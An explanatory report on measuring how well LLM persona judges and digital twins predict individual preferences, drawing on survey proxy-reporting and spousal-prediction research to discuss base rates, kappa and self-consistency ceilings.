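# Can simulated persona judges stand in for real people in preference evaluation?

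## The question and how accuracy is measured

A simulated persona judge is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads a description of a person and predicts which option that person would prefer, such as which of two chatbot answers, products or policies. The description is called the persona, and it may contain only an age and an occupation or include hundreds of the person's past answers. The real individual is the target person, and anyone who answers on that individual's behalf, human or model, is a proxy. People have long served as proxies for one another in household surveys and hospitals, so much of what is known about proxies predates language models.

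A case from October 2026 shows the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities recruited ChatGPT users and took questions from their chat histories. A model then answered each question twice, once with stored facts about the user and once without. One user had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The nine stored facts included that the user worked best around noon and had played a football video game after work. The answer without memory proposed two blocks of work that day, the main one at whatever time the user focuses best, and a run-through in the evening. The answer with memory put the main block from 12 to 2 p.m., since noon was the user's productive time. The user rated the answer without memory "much better" and gave no reason.

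Now give a model the question, the nine facts and both answers, and ask it which answer this user would prefer. The noon schedule is the natural guess, and it is wrong. The researchers put 291 pairs of this kind to GPT-5.2, all of them pairs on which the user had a clear preference, and the model matched the user 58.1% of the time. That number means little by itself. Somebody who ignored the users and always picked the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. And when some of the users judged the same pairs again three days later, they stuck to their clear preferences in only 73.9% of cases. (The researchers had chosen pairs in which memory changed the answer a good deal, so none of these figures describes everyday questions.)

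The instructions for such a judge are usually short. The prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) contains a conversation, two responses and the user's preference profile. The model must make a "rational, preference-consistent judgment", and it returns a brief explanation and the word "First" or "Second". Real people may not choose consistently with their profiles, as the presentation case suggests.

### What developers want from it

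Simulated judges are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than real ones. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators and then generated 161,280 simulated ones. Simulation is also attractive in personalisation research, because only the person an assistant was tailored to can say whether the tailoring worked, and the developer needs to ask again after every change. Public research on personalisation methods therefore tends to rely on simulated users, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X*. A simulated user is a model that plays a person in a conversation and may also judge it afterwards.

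Both researchers and companies use these methods in 2026. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses the model gpt-6-luna to choose between answers on behalf of its personas. Market research companies often offer digital twins, which are simulations of real, identified people built from each person's own recorded answers. The polling company YouGov (2026) promotes its own twins. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a study whose twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they simulated. In November, Popular AI (2026) described in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* a test by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs in which simulated consumers reached about 90% of human survey reliability. The two findings need not conflict, since a simulation can reproduce the pattern of a survey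 and still be wrong about the individuals in it.

How much that matters depends on the job. A developer who wants to know which of four chatbots most people like best can tolerate mistakes about individuals if they cancel out. Mistakes can't cancel out when an app has to choose an answer for one particular customer. A laboratory may instead want preference labels, records that a person prefers one option to another, to train a model. If that model is meant to please people in general, random errors in the labels do limited harm, but the model will learn any error that is always in the same direction. In the ChatGPT data, for example, GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of pairs when it judged them in both display orders, while the users chose it in 45.0%.

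### Individual and aggregate accuracy

Individual accuracy is how often a proxy's answer matches the answer of the particular person it represents. Aggregate accuracy is how closely the average or ranking from many proxies matches that from the people they represent. A judge can have perfect aggregate accuracy and be useless about individuals. Take four people who each choose between answer A and answer B, and a judge that holds the four correct answers but has shuffled them among the people:

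| Person | Real preference | Judge's prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | yes |
| Ben | A | B | no |
| Chloe | B | A | no |
| Dev | B | B | yes |

Half the people prefer A and half the predictions are A, so the average is exactly right. But the judge is right about two of the four people, which is no better than random guessing, so a developer can't learn what Dev prefers from the judge's prediction.

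Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, carried out this shuffle on real data. They took predictions from digital twins of 1,728 survey participants and measured how well each twin's departures from the average answer tracked its own participant's departures. The predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variance in the participants' departures. They then reassigned the predictions among participants in the same study 10,000 times. This left each question's average prediction unchanged, but the share of variance fell to 0.036% at most. The twins therefore carried some information about their own participants, though not much, and comparing averages could not have shown either fact. Yet among 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers, Ahn and colleagues counted 35 that checked averages but nothing more detailed, and six that compared predictions with each participant's own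 answers across several questions.

### Chance and base rates

Some agreement happens by chance. A random guess matches half the time with two options, a third of the time with three and a quarter with four. On rating scales, random answers can score higher than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured a twin's accuracy as 1 minus the prediction's distance from the real answer as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers.

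A base-rate prediction, which is made from what most people prefer with no knowledge of the individual, is harder to beat than random guessing. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 US adults and tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. Random guessing scored 35%, predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 59.3%, and a simulation that knew each person's demographic details scored 60.4%. The demographic simulation therefore beat random guessing by about 25 points but the base rate by only about one.

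In the study by He and colleagues, annotators could choose the first answer, the second, or neutral, so random guessing would be right one third of the time. A model with no persona scored 45.2% on judging which answer was less harmful. Annotators chose neutral 43.9% of the time, however, so always answering "neutral" would have scored nearly as well. The researchers also compared their persona-based judges with a tougher baseline, which always predicted each annotator's own most frequent label. On average, the judges did not reliably beat it.

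Whether a simple rule is a fair baseline for the judge depends on what the developer could have known. When the ChatGPT users had clear preferences, they leaned towards the memory version of answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 and towards the plain version of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule that followed these three leanings and used no information about individual users would have matched about 64% of the choices, going by the counts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, against the judge's 58.1%. But somebody has to ask real users before the leanings are known. The same reservation applies to a result from Ahn and colleagues, who found that the average human answer to a question predicted individuals better than a language model did in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A developer who already has those human answers may have little need for a simulated judge.

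### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for free agreement. It compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement to expect if each party kept its own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but answered independently of the other:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than independent answers would give. The four-person judge above scores 0.

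The correction can be large. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency department patients, none of whom were there for a stroke. Each patient named a companion as surrogate, the person who would decide for them if they could not. In one scenario, patient and surrogate separately chose between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment in the event of a stroke.

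| | Patient: yes | Patient: no |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate: no | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 192 of 200 cases, so observed agreement is 0.96. Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 195 times, a rate of 97.5%. If they had chosen independently at these rates, both would choose the drug with probability 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.9506 and both would decline it with probability 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.951, and kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

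Bryant and colleagues consider that verdict unfair. They attribute it to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa comes out low even when the pairs agree often, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. They suggest that another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, is more meaningful, and it comes to 0.96. The two coefficients differ only in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question, AC1 uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of yes answers. This gives 0.049, compared with 0.951 for kappa.

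The 96% match rate is enough for a hospital that only wants to know how often a surrogate's choice would match the patient's, but it doesn't show whether surrogates know their patients. Predicting "yes" for everybody would have matched 195 patients, three more than the surrogates did, and the surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. A surrogate could also have arrived at "yes" by projection, which is using one's own preference to predict someone else's. The table gives little sign of individual knowledge, though with only five refusals it could hardly have given a strong one.

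### Correlation across people and across questions

For ratings, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. They can calculate it across questions, by comparing one person's answers to many questions with the predicted answers, or across people, by comparing many people's answers to one question with the predicted answers.

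Correlation across questions and correlation across people can differ widely. Suppose that customers generally like free delivery, are lukewarm about a loyalty card and hate late fees. If a judge predicts ratings of 6, 4 and 1 for every customer, its predictions will correlate well across questions with almost any customer's ratings, but they will not show which customers value the loyalty card more than others. Peng and colleagues measured the correlation across people for 164 outcomes and found an average of 0.197. They note that the much higher correlation Park and colleagues had reported for their own simulations was across questions.

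Correlation across people also doesn't show whether predictions are at the right level. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full persona might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same for both kinds of twin, but only the full-persona twins put the two people in the right order. That is enough for a company that wants to know which customers are more likely to buy, but not when the level matters, such as when one point decides whether a person accepts or declines an offer.

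A correlation across people also can't be computed for the ChatGPT users, because it requires many people to judge the same thing, and each user judged answers to their own questions.

### The person's own consistency as a ceiling

People do not always agree with themselves, and it would be odd to demand more of a proxy. The self-consistency ceiling is how well a person's answers agree with that same person's other answers to the same question, and it serves as a practical upper limit. With a floor and a ceiling in hand, one can rescale:

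rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A score of 0 means the proxy does no better than guessing, and 1 means it matches the person as well as the person matches themselves. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a similar measure for economic models, which divides the improvement over a naive rule by the largest achievable improvement. They did so because raw accuracy can't be compared across problems. An accuracy of 55% is impressive for predicting the direction of a stock price but very poor for predicting the movement of a planet. Their ceiling is the best prediction the available information allows, rather than the person's own consistency. If a persona contains only age and sex, that ceiling may be far below the person's consistency, and a low rescaled score may then reflect the persona more than the model.

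The base rate can replace chance in the formula, and often should. The table shows both versions for GPT-5.2 with the ChatGPT users' memories and for two of the simulations by Park and colleagues, one given only demographics and one given each person's two-hour interview and survey answers.

| Judge or simulation | Accuracy | Chance | Base rate | Ceiling | Rescaled from chance | Rescaled from base rate |
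|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with user memories | 58.1% | 50% | 55.0% | 73.9% | 34% | 16% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 35% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 57% | 5% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 35% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 85% | 67% |

Some studies skip the subtraction and divide accuracy by the ceiling, which produces higher scores. The demographic simulation would score 76% this way. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed an evaluation of this type from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins of over 2,000 people. The twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, while using the average human answer as the prediction for everyone reached 92.6%. The 90% in the Colgate-Palmolive test is also a share of human reliability, and Popular AI warns against reading it as 90% accuracy in predicting purchases.

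The meaning of a ceiling depends on how researchers measure it. Some use a single session. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings of four chatbots into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave in the same trial. The favourite matched 68.8% of the time. People rarely change their minds within minutes, but part of the mismatch may arise because rating and ranking are different tasks. Asking the identical question again later avoids this problem and gives people time to forget their first answer, but the figure then includes real changes of mind. The gap was three days for the ChatGPT users, two weeks for Park and colleagues (79.5%) and about four weeks for *Twin-2K-500* (81.7%). These percentages are not comparable because the questions, scoring and chance levels differ.

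Ceilings can also be imprecise or missing. The 73.9% for the ChatGPT users comes from 46 comparisons by ten people and could easily be ten points off, so the 16% in the table is rough. He and colleagues did not run a delayed retest, which they list as a limitation.

A few studies use agreement between different people as the benchmark instead. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the majority vote of human annotators. Experts reached 0.724 with each other, so the paper puts the model at 67% of human agreement. This comparison is sensible for a judge meant to replace one expert among several, but it does not measure how well anybody could predict a given person. It also slightly favors the model, because a majority vote is less noisy than the single votes behind the experts' figure.

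Even when retest agreement is measured well, a judge's accuracy can exceed it. If a user picks the same answer eight times out of ten whenever the question comes up, two of this user's answers will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This happens to be the three-day figure for the ChatGPT users when slight preferences count as well as clear ones. A judge that always predicted the user's usual choice would be right 80% of the time. The judge does better because the user's inconsistency affects both answers in a retest but only one side of the comparison with a steady prediction. A judge can therefore score above 1 on the rescaled measure, and one that scores exactly 1 may still be able to predict the person's choices more accurately.

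## What surveys learn when one household member answers for another

Government statisticians have relied on proxies for decades. In the US Current Population Survey, one person reports on the employment of everybody aged 16 or over in the household (Triplett, *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, 2010). *Closing the Gaps* (Contreras, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of labour force surveys, in half of which proxies gave 30% to 50% of the responses. Household members usually know far more about a person than a short persona contains. Questions they can't answer accurately are probably hard for a simulated judge too, unless the persona includes something the person never told the family.

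### Which questions an informant may answer

Surveys use informants mainly to save money, since interviewing every adult in a household takes repeated visits or calls. Some people also can't answer for themselves, such as young children and severely ill patients. Sometimes the informant knows more, and Triplett gives the examples of the family member who pays the bills and the one who cooks the meals.

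According to *An Analysis of the Accuracy of Spousal Reports* (Smith, 1985), researchers usually consider it safe for one household member to answer for another on questions about the household as a whole (such as whether the family owns its home), activities the two shared, and basic or visible facts about a person, such as age, religion or tobacco use.

Statistics Canada's National Population Health Survey limited what one household member could answer for another, as Shields describes in *Proxy reporting in the National Population Health Survey*. For a general questionnaire on work, schooling and diagnosed conditions, interviewers asked one knowledgeable person about everyone, and the manual suggested the mother. For a more detailed health questionnaire, they chose one member at random, who had to answer for themselves unless something such as a disability prevented it. If only a proxy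 was available, interviewers left the questions on mental health and social support blank. Under World Bank guidance on employment questions, by contrast, a proxy's report is greatly preferable to no answer, according to Kilic, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022) in *Are You Being Asked?*. The difference makes sense because another person could have seen whether somebody worked last week.

### How an informant arrives at an answer

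An informant can only report what they have seen or heard. Shields notes that a husband may not tell his wife about an ulcer, and a teenager may hide her smoking from her parents. Pain and distress are hard to see even when nobody hides them.

Informants also remember behaviour differently from the people they answer for. *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding* (Schwarz and Wellens, 1994) starts from the actor-observer difference, a finding in social psychology that people tend to explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by their character. The person who acted remembers particular episodes, including doubts and circumstances that nobody else noticed. An observer has fewer episodes to draw on and infers the answer from a general impression of what the person is like.

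In one experiment that Schwarz and Wellens report, people thought aloud while giving their own or someone else's opinion of groups such as labour unions and the Ku Klux Klan. When they gave their own opinions, they drew on features of the group in 42.1% of responses and on facts about themselves in 14.0%. When they answered for someone else, they drew on features of the group in 11.1% of responses and on facts about that person in 37.5%.

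Answers based on a general impression of someone are too consistent with one another. Schwarz and Wellens asked 132 shoppers in Mannheim, Germany, how much they or their spouses liked the main political parties. Among people rating for themselves, liking the conservative party had almost no correlation with liking the Social Democrats (−0.07). Among those rating for a spouse, the correlation was −0.57, as if they assumed that a spouse who liked one party must dislike the other. Most of the shoppers were women, so most of the spouses were men, who may really have had more consistent political views. A follow-up with 20 couples, in which men and women answered both for themselves and for their spouses, found the same tendency on six of eight topics, though most of the differences on individual topics were not statistically significant.

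The same 20 couples reported how much television they and their partners watched on a typical day and how much they had watched the day before. The two figures correlated at 0.52 when people described themselves and at 0.83 when they described their partners, apparently because people often assumed their partner's previous day had been typical. A simulated judge that picks the noon schedule for the ChatGPT user with a presentation likewise infers a choice on one particular afternoon from what the user is usually like.

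Projection is another shortcut. *Perceptions of Disability* (Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau, 2004) describes informants who start with their own answer and then adjust it for how the other person differs. This is easy in a household interview, where informants have often just answered the same question about themselves.

The informant then has to match an impression to one of the answers offered, and those options can influence the choice. In an experiment that Schwarz and Wellens summarise, students reported weekly television viewing on a scale with either mostly low or mostly high numbers of hours. The share reporting more than 10 hours was higher on the high scale, rising from 12% to 44% when students described themselves and from 13% to 71% when they described a "typical undergraduate". In a later survey of couples, the scale affected reports about partners only slightly more than self-reports.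 People seem to rely more on the options when they know less about the person they are describing, which is a reason to expect problems with personas that contain little detail.

Finally, informants may not want to say what they know, or may not try hard to remember it. But they can also be more candid than the person they are answering for, because they find it less uncomfortable to disclose someone else's embarrassing condition than their own.

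### Reporting error or a real difference

The people who answered for themselves differed from those whom others described. In the general Canadian questionnaire, informants answered for 53.9% of males and 31.0% of females, and for 81.6% of those aged 12 to 17. Among otherwise similar people, the odds of having someone else answer were 1.8 times as high for those in poor health as for those in excellent health. So if reported illness differs between the two groups, part of the gap may be real.

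Body weight shows how misleading a simple comparison of informants' answers with self-reports can be. *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey* (Reither and Utz, 2009) examined about 1.7 million adults in that US survey from 1976 to 2002. Until 1996, informants answered for 31% of the adults. Reported height was the same whoever answered. For non-Black men, the weights informants gave averaged 0.37 pounds higher than self-reports. Once Reither and Utz accounted for age, marriage, education, work and the period of the interview, informants' figures were 1.27 pounds lower than self-reports. The adjusted shortfall was 3.43 pounds for Black men, 5.31 for non-Black women and 7.15 for Black women.

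Averaging does not cancel out these errors. When the survey stopped using informants for adults in 1997, the average reported body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, jumped. People usually understate their own weight, so the informants' answers were probably even less accurate.

Statistical adjustment helps only with characteristics the survey measured. Another option is to compare two descriptions of the same population. Smith did this with the General Social Survey, which interviews one randomly chosen adult per household and also asks about that adult's spouse. Married respondents and their spouses are both samples of married people, so the two sets of answers should have the same distribution. The distributions differed significantly in only five of sixteen comparisons, most of which included 6,000 to 11,000 cases, and they matched for education and occupation.

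Smith traced one of the five differences to sampling rather than reporting error. In the survey, 55.2% of spouses but only 48.2% of respondents worked full time, because interviewers had reached too few full-time workers in some years and too few men in others. People in these groups were still counted when their spouses were interviewed. The gap in ancestry answers more likely reflected real ignorance. Respondents named an average of 1.54 countries of origin for themselves and 1.24 for their spouses, though the main ancestry matched closely.

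Smith concludes that spouses' reports were as accurate as self-reports overall, but the comparison shows only aggregate accuracy, since nobody interviewed the described spouses.

The Canadian survey produced two data files describing the same population, so Shields could also compare them. Informants supplied 42% of the general information in one file and 28% in the other. The file with fewer informants showed higher rates of non-food allergies (22.4% against 20.0%) and of arthritis or rheumatism (13.8% against 12.6%). The rates of diabetes (3.2%) and heart disease (3.9%) were the same in both. Informants seem to miss minor complaints but notice serious ones. Shields acknowledges that people may instead over-report their own complaints, such as back pain that no doctor has diagnosed.

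### Asking both people

To measure how accurately an informant answers for a particular person, researchers need that person's own answer. The US Census Bureau uses paired cognitive interviews for this before it decides whether to accept informants on a new topic. *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies* (Katz, Luck and Fulton, 2022) describes how interviewers question two members of a household separately, each about themselves and the other. Interviewers also ask how the informant worked out the answers and how confident they felt. Researchers then calculate how often the two people's answers match on each question.

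Katz and colleagues interviewed 21 pairs of household members about volunteering and civic life and 14 pairs about computers and the internet. On yes-or-no questions, one person's answers about the other matched the other's own answers 36% to 100% of the time, depending on the question. Questions about email and text messaging had some of the highest match rates, since people in one household write to each other. Answers about whether the other person looked at health records online matched less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Answers to scale questions matched exactly in 23% to 55% of cases, and in 54% to 87% if answers one point apart also counted. Answers to numerical questions, such as hours spent volunteering, matched in 21% to 30% of cases.

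Unrelated housemates matched slightly more often than relatives did. The difference could easily be chance with so few pairs, but it doesn't support the idea that family ties help on everyday topics. Katz and colleagues also mention an earlier analysis in which informants who found a question easy were not clearly more likely to be right.

Long marriages don't guarantee agreement either. *A pilot study among older adults* (2016) compared self-reports with spousal reports for 25 Iowa couples who had been married for 46 years on average. The couples came from a volunteer registry, and most participants were healthy and well educated. Each spouse completed a health survey for themselves and, after a ten-minute break, for the other. The two reports agreed in 71% to 98% of cases on whether someone had a given medical condition, but in at most 56% of cases on current ratings of health, vision,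 hearing and memory, which had five possible answers. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of options. But agreement was also poor on how many times the spouse had seen a doctor, which is a factual question, though a hard one to remember the answer to for people who averaged eight visits in two years.

### Checking against records

When an informant and the target person disagree, the target person is not always right. Berk, Horgan and Meyers (1986) compared answers to a national household survey with information from the respondents' medical providers. Using informants did not increase misreporting. Informants made about as many errors as self-respondents about mental illness and appeared to make fewer about stigmatized physical conditions. These results are hard to reconcile with other record checks, cited by Shields, in which informants missed more than self-respondents did.

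Results were similarly mixed in an earlier study, in which the Iowa researchers linked interviews with 4,910 Americans aged 70 or more to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme. Informants left out fewer conditions and services than self-respondents did, but they reported more that had no matching claim. On the use of health services, spouses were about as accurate as the patients, and adult sons and daughters were the most accurate, which the researchers attribute to memory loss among the parents. A person's own answer is therefore a questionable standard for facts that the person may have forgotten. Preferences have no comparable medical record, and the person's own answers are usually the best standard available.

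### Letting chance decide who answers

Random assignment keeps the choice of respondent from depending on who happens to be at home. Lee and colleagues had interviewers telephone 1,002 US households with at least two members aged 40 or over. They randomly selected one person to answer for themselves and one other member, and called 800 of the households again about two weeks later. The same person was to answer again in half of the households, and the other person in the other half. Among other things, interviewers asked whether the respondent considered themselves, or the other person, to have a disability.

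In the first round, self-respondents said yes in 16.2% of cases and informants in 15.8%. In the second round, the figures were 17.1% and 12.0%, a significant difference. Lee and colleagues suspect that some households did not follow the selection rule in the first round, which could have hidden a difference.

The repeat interviews show how steady the answers were:

| Who answered in the two rounds | Answer changed |
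|---|---|
| Informant both times | 5.7% |
| Target person both times | 8.2% |
| Target person once, informant once | 11.8% |

Informants were more consistent than the people they described, as the account by Schwarz and Wellens predicts, but the difference between 5.7% and 8.2% could be due to chance. Among informants, spouses were more consistent than other relatives and housemates. More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate, because an informant who never notices a change will give the same answer every time.

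The table also allows a rough calculation of individual accuracy. The target person's answer matched an informant's in 88.2% of cases and their own, when asked again, in 91.8%, which is the self-consistency ceiling. Always predicting "no disability" would have matched about 83%, so informants covered a little over half of the distance between that base rate and the ceiling. GPT-5.2 with user memories covered only 16%, although a question about disability is hardly comparable with a choice between two chatbot answers.

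In a 2008 US survey of arts participation, interviewers chose one partner in each couple at random to report on both partners' activities. Partners described 5,926 of the 18,444 adults in the data. Triplett found that leaving out their reports barely changed most estimates. Cinema attendance was 53.3% either way, and book reading rose from 54.3% to 55.6%. Since partners supplied about a third of the data, the rise in book reading implies that their reports put it about four points lower than self-reports did, ignoring survey weights. The partners may have missed some reading, or people may have exaggerated their own.

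Experiments on employment show that the direction of the error can vary by place. In Tanzania, Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2012), in *Do labor statistics depend on how and to whom the question was asked?*, randomly varied whether workers answered for themselves or another household member answered for them. Reported employment was substantially lower for men when someone else answered, mostly because informants missed farm work, but not for women. The error for men was smaller when the informant was a spouse or had some schooling. The World Bank's *Measuring work* reports a shortfall of 13 percentage points for men and 8 for women, though the published article does not report the difference for women.

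Elsewhere, informants under-reported the work of women and girls. *What Did They Say?* compares the reports of Indian spouses and finds that husbands understated their wives' employment, while wives' reports of their husbands' employment matched what the husbands said themselves. *He Said, She Said* (2019) describes randomised experiments among coffee-growing households in Ethiopia, in which male informants under-reported girls' work by 7 to 10 points. Kilic and colleagues compared two national surveys in Malawi that used the same questionnaire. The share of women recorded as running a business was 3.6 points lower in the survey that accepted informants, but interviewers also conducted the two surveys differently, so informants may not explain the whole gap.

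Contreras and colleagues randomly assigned households in El Salvador either to a survey that accepted answers from informants or to one in which interviewers made up to five attempts to reach each person. They found no significant average effect, but insisting on self-reports reduced the employment gap between younger and older men by 13.9 points. Informants can misdescribe one group even when the average seems accurate, and a correction based on one country may increase the error in another.

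### From visible facts to attitudes

Informants do best on facts that are visible, lasting and important, such as a spouse's education, height or diabetes. They do worse on facts that change or that nobody has much reason to remember, such as weight, doctor's visits and hours of volunteering. The evidence does not clearly show that they do worst on attitudes.

Schwarz and Wellens report the best direct comparison, which comes from telephone interviews with both partners in 200 couples in an Illinois county. The researchers calculated correlations across people, separately for topics that the couple discussed more and less often.

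| Question | Discussed more | Discussed less |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Health rating | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Books read for fun | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Doctor's visits | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| View of the National Rifle Association | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| View of labour unions | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| View of women's groups | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| View of environmental groups | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Average for behaviour and circumstances | 0.49 | 0.41 |
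| Average for attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

On average, people reported their partners' attitudes about as accurately as their partners' behaviour, but accuracy varied much more among questions of the same kind than between the two kinds. For example, people reported their partner's view of a gun lobby more accurately than the number of times their partner had seen a doctor.

These correlations may exaggerate how well partners know each other's views. Couples often share political views, so informants who merely projected their own onto their partners would still produce a positive correlation. Separating knowledge from projection requires taking the informants' own attitudes into account, and Schwarz and Wellens do not report correlations that do so. A correlation also would not reveal a uniform bias, such as informants making every partner sound a little too hostile to unions.

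Other evidence on subjective questions is scattered. In pilot studies by the International Labour Organization, which Kilic and colleagues cite, informants answering for others reported less desire to work than people reported for themselves. In Smith's data, 67.2% of husbands and 64.1% of wives called their marriage very happy. The husbands and wives came from different couples and gave their own opinions rather than predicting their spouses', but the gap suggests that spouses see the same marriage slightly differently.

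The evidence is thin partly because some agencies' rules leave subjective questions blank when only an informant is available, so the agencies never learn how well the informant would have answered. The studies in which informants did answer such questions are mostly small, and they collected ratings or opinions rather than choices between two options. Researchers have asked couples to make such choices in studies of consumer taste.

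## How well partners predict each other's preferences

In studies of consumer taste, one partner predicts how the other would rate a dish, a film or a piece of furniture, and researchers compare the prediction with the other partner's actual rating. A simulated persona judge has almost the same task, but it bases its predictions on a written persona instead of time spent with the person.

### From strangers to spouses

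Accuracy varies widely between studies. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their spouse. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) reports that the correlation between prediction and reality in that study was 0.08 for the average consumer and 0.51 for the spouse. It also cites Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986), who found a correlation of 0.27 when spouses predicted each other's preferences for new product concepts.

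Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, report one of the higher correlations, 0.57 for dating couples. In each of 57 couples, one person rated how much they enjoyed 37 activities, such as going to a bar or cleaning their room, and the other predicted the ratings. Tastes that most people share inflate this correlation because it is calculated across activities. People's ratings correlated at 0.28 even with predictions made for somebody else's partner. The correlation across people was much weaker than 0.57. Predictions of how much a partner enjoyed the activities overall correlated with the partner's own average at 0.20, which could be chance. Predictors named the exact rating 29% of the time, compared with 14% for random guesses.

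College roommates reached 0.44 at the start of the semester, when they had just met, and 0.51 six weeks later. They rated only nine activities, so the comparison with couples is rough, but people seem able to predict each other's preferences fairly well soon after meeting.

### Starting from one's own taste

Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale explained spouses' predictions as anchoring and adjustment, the shortcut that some household informants also take. The predictor's own rating is the anchor. A man who would rate cannelloni with shrimp 4 out of 4, and who knows that his wife is less fond of seafood, might predict a 3. In simplified form, the prediction is a weighted average:

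prediction = w × own rating + (1 − w) × estimate from other information

When w is 1, the prediction is pure projection. The best value of w is high if the two people are alike or the predictor's other information is poor, and low if the two people differ and the predictor knows how.

Hoch's results suggest that people often project their own attitudes onto others too little. Of those who predicted the average consumer, 63% gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with only 24% of those who predicted a spouse and 16% of those who predicted fellow students. Across all three groups, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes. They apparently had trouble picking out other useful information and applying it consistently, so their adjustments often made their predictions worse.

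Projection can work even between strangers, because most people have similar tastes on most things. If 70% of people like a dish, two people chosen at random will agree about it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so copying one's own answer is more accurate than tossing a coin. Predicting that everyone likes the dish would be right 70% of the time, but that requires knowing the base rate. Projection works better for partners because they agree more often than strangers do.

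However, using one's own rating to predict another person's gives the wrong answer whenever their tastes differ. This is also a worry when relatives choose medical treatment for a patient. One's own enthusiasm may be especially misleading. The University of Michigan's *Can't find the perfect gift?* (2007) describes research by the marketing professor Andrew Gershoff and two colleagues, who found that the more people like an item, the less accurately they estimate others' preferences for it.

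### A test with dishes, films and kitchens

Scheibehenne and colleagues tested how much partners know about each other's tastes beyond what they could infer from their own tastes and everybody else's. They asked 58 couples to rate 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 small kitchens. The researchers chose unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people would have to work out their partner's rating rather than remember it. Each person saw a picture and a short description of every item and rated how much they liked it, with 1 as the lowest rating and 4 as the highest. Then, in separate cubicles, partners predicted each other's ratings of all 118 items.

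| Way of predicting the partner's rating | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0% |
| Copying one's own rating | 34.5% |
| Most common rating of each item | 39.9% |
| Partners' actual predictions | 40.2% |
| Partners' estimate of their own accuracy | 61.7% |

The predictions were well above chance and nearly six points better than copying. But someone who had never met the couple and knew only how the other participants had rated each item would have done just as well.

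That baseline is a little unfair to the partners, who had not seen the other participants' ratings. In a later session, participants guessed how an average person of their partner's age and sex would rate each item. Younger participants named the most common rating for 33.4% of items, and older participants for 44.4%. They knew too little about typical ratings to have matched 40.2% of their partner's ratings from general knowledge alone, so they must have used something they knew about the partner or had in common with them.

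Partners gave the same rating to 34.5% of the 118 items, or about 41, and different ratings to the other 77. People correctly predicted their partner's rating for 57.4% of the items they agreed on (about 23) and 31.2% of those they disagreed on (about 24). If they had always predicted that their partner's rating would match their own, they would have been right on all 41 items they agreed on and none of the others. Departing from their own ratings therefore lost them about 17 correct predictions and gained them 24, a net gain of about seven.

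Partners predicted each other's preferences best for dishes (45.8%), followed by films (41.5%) and kitchens (33.1%). Participants' stated interest in the three subjects followed the same order. Couples also eat together far more often than they choose a kitchen, so they get more practice and feedback on food. Strong likes and dislikes were easier to predict than mild ones (43.8% against 37.7%), perhaps because people talk about them more.

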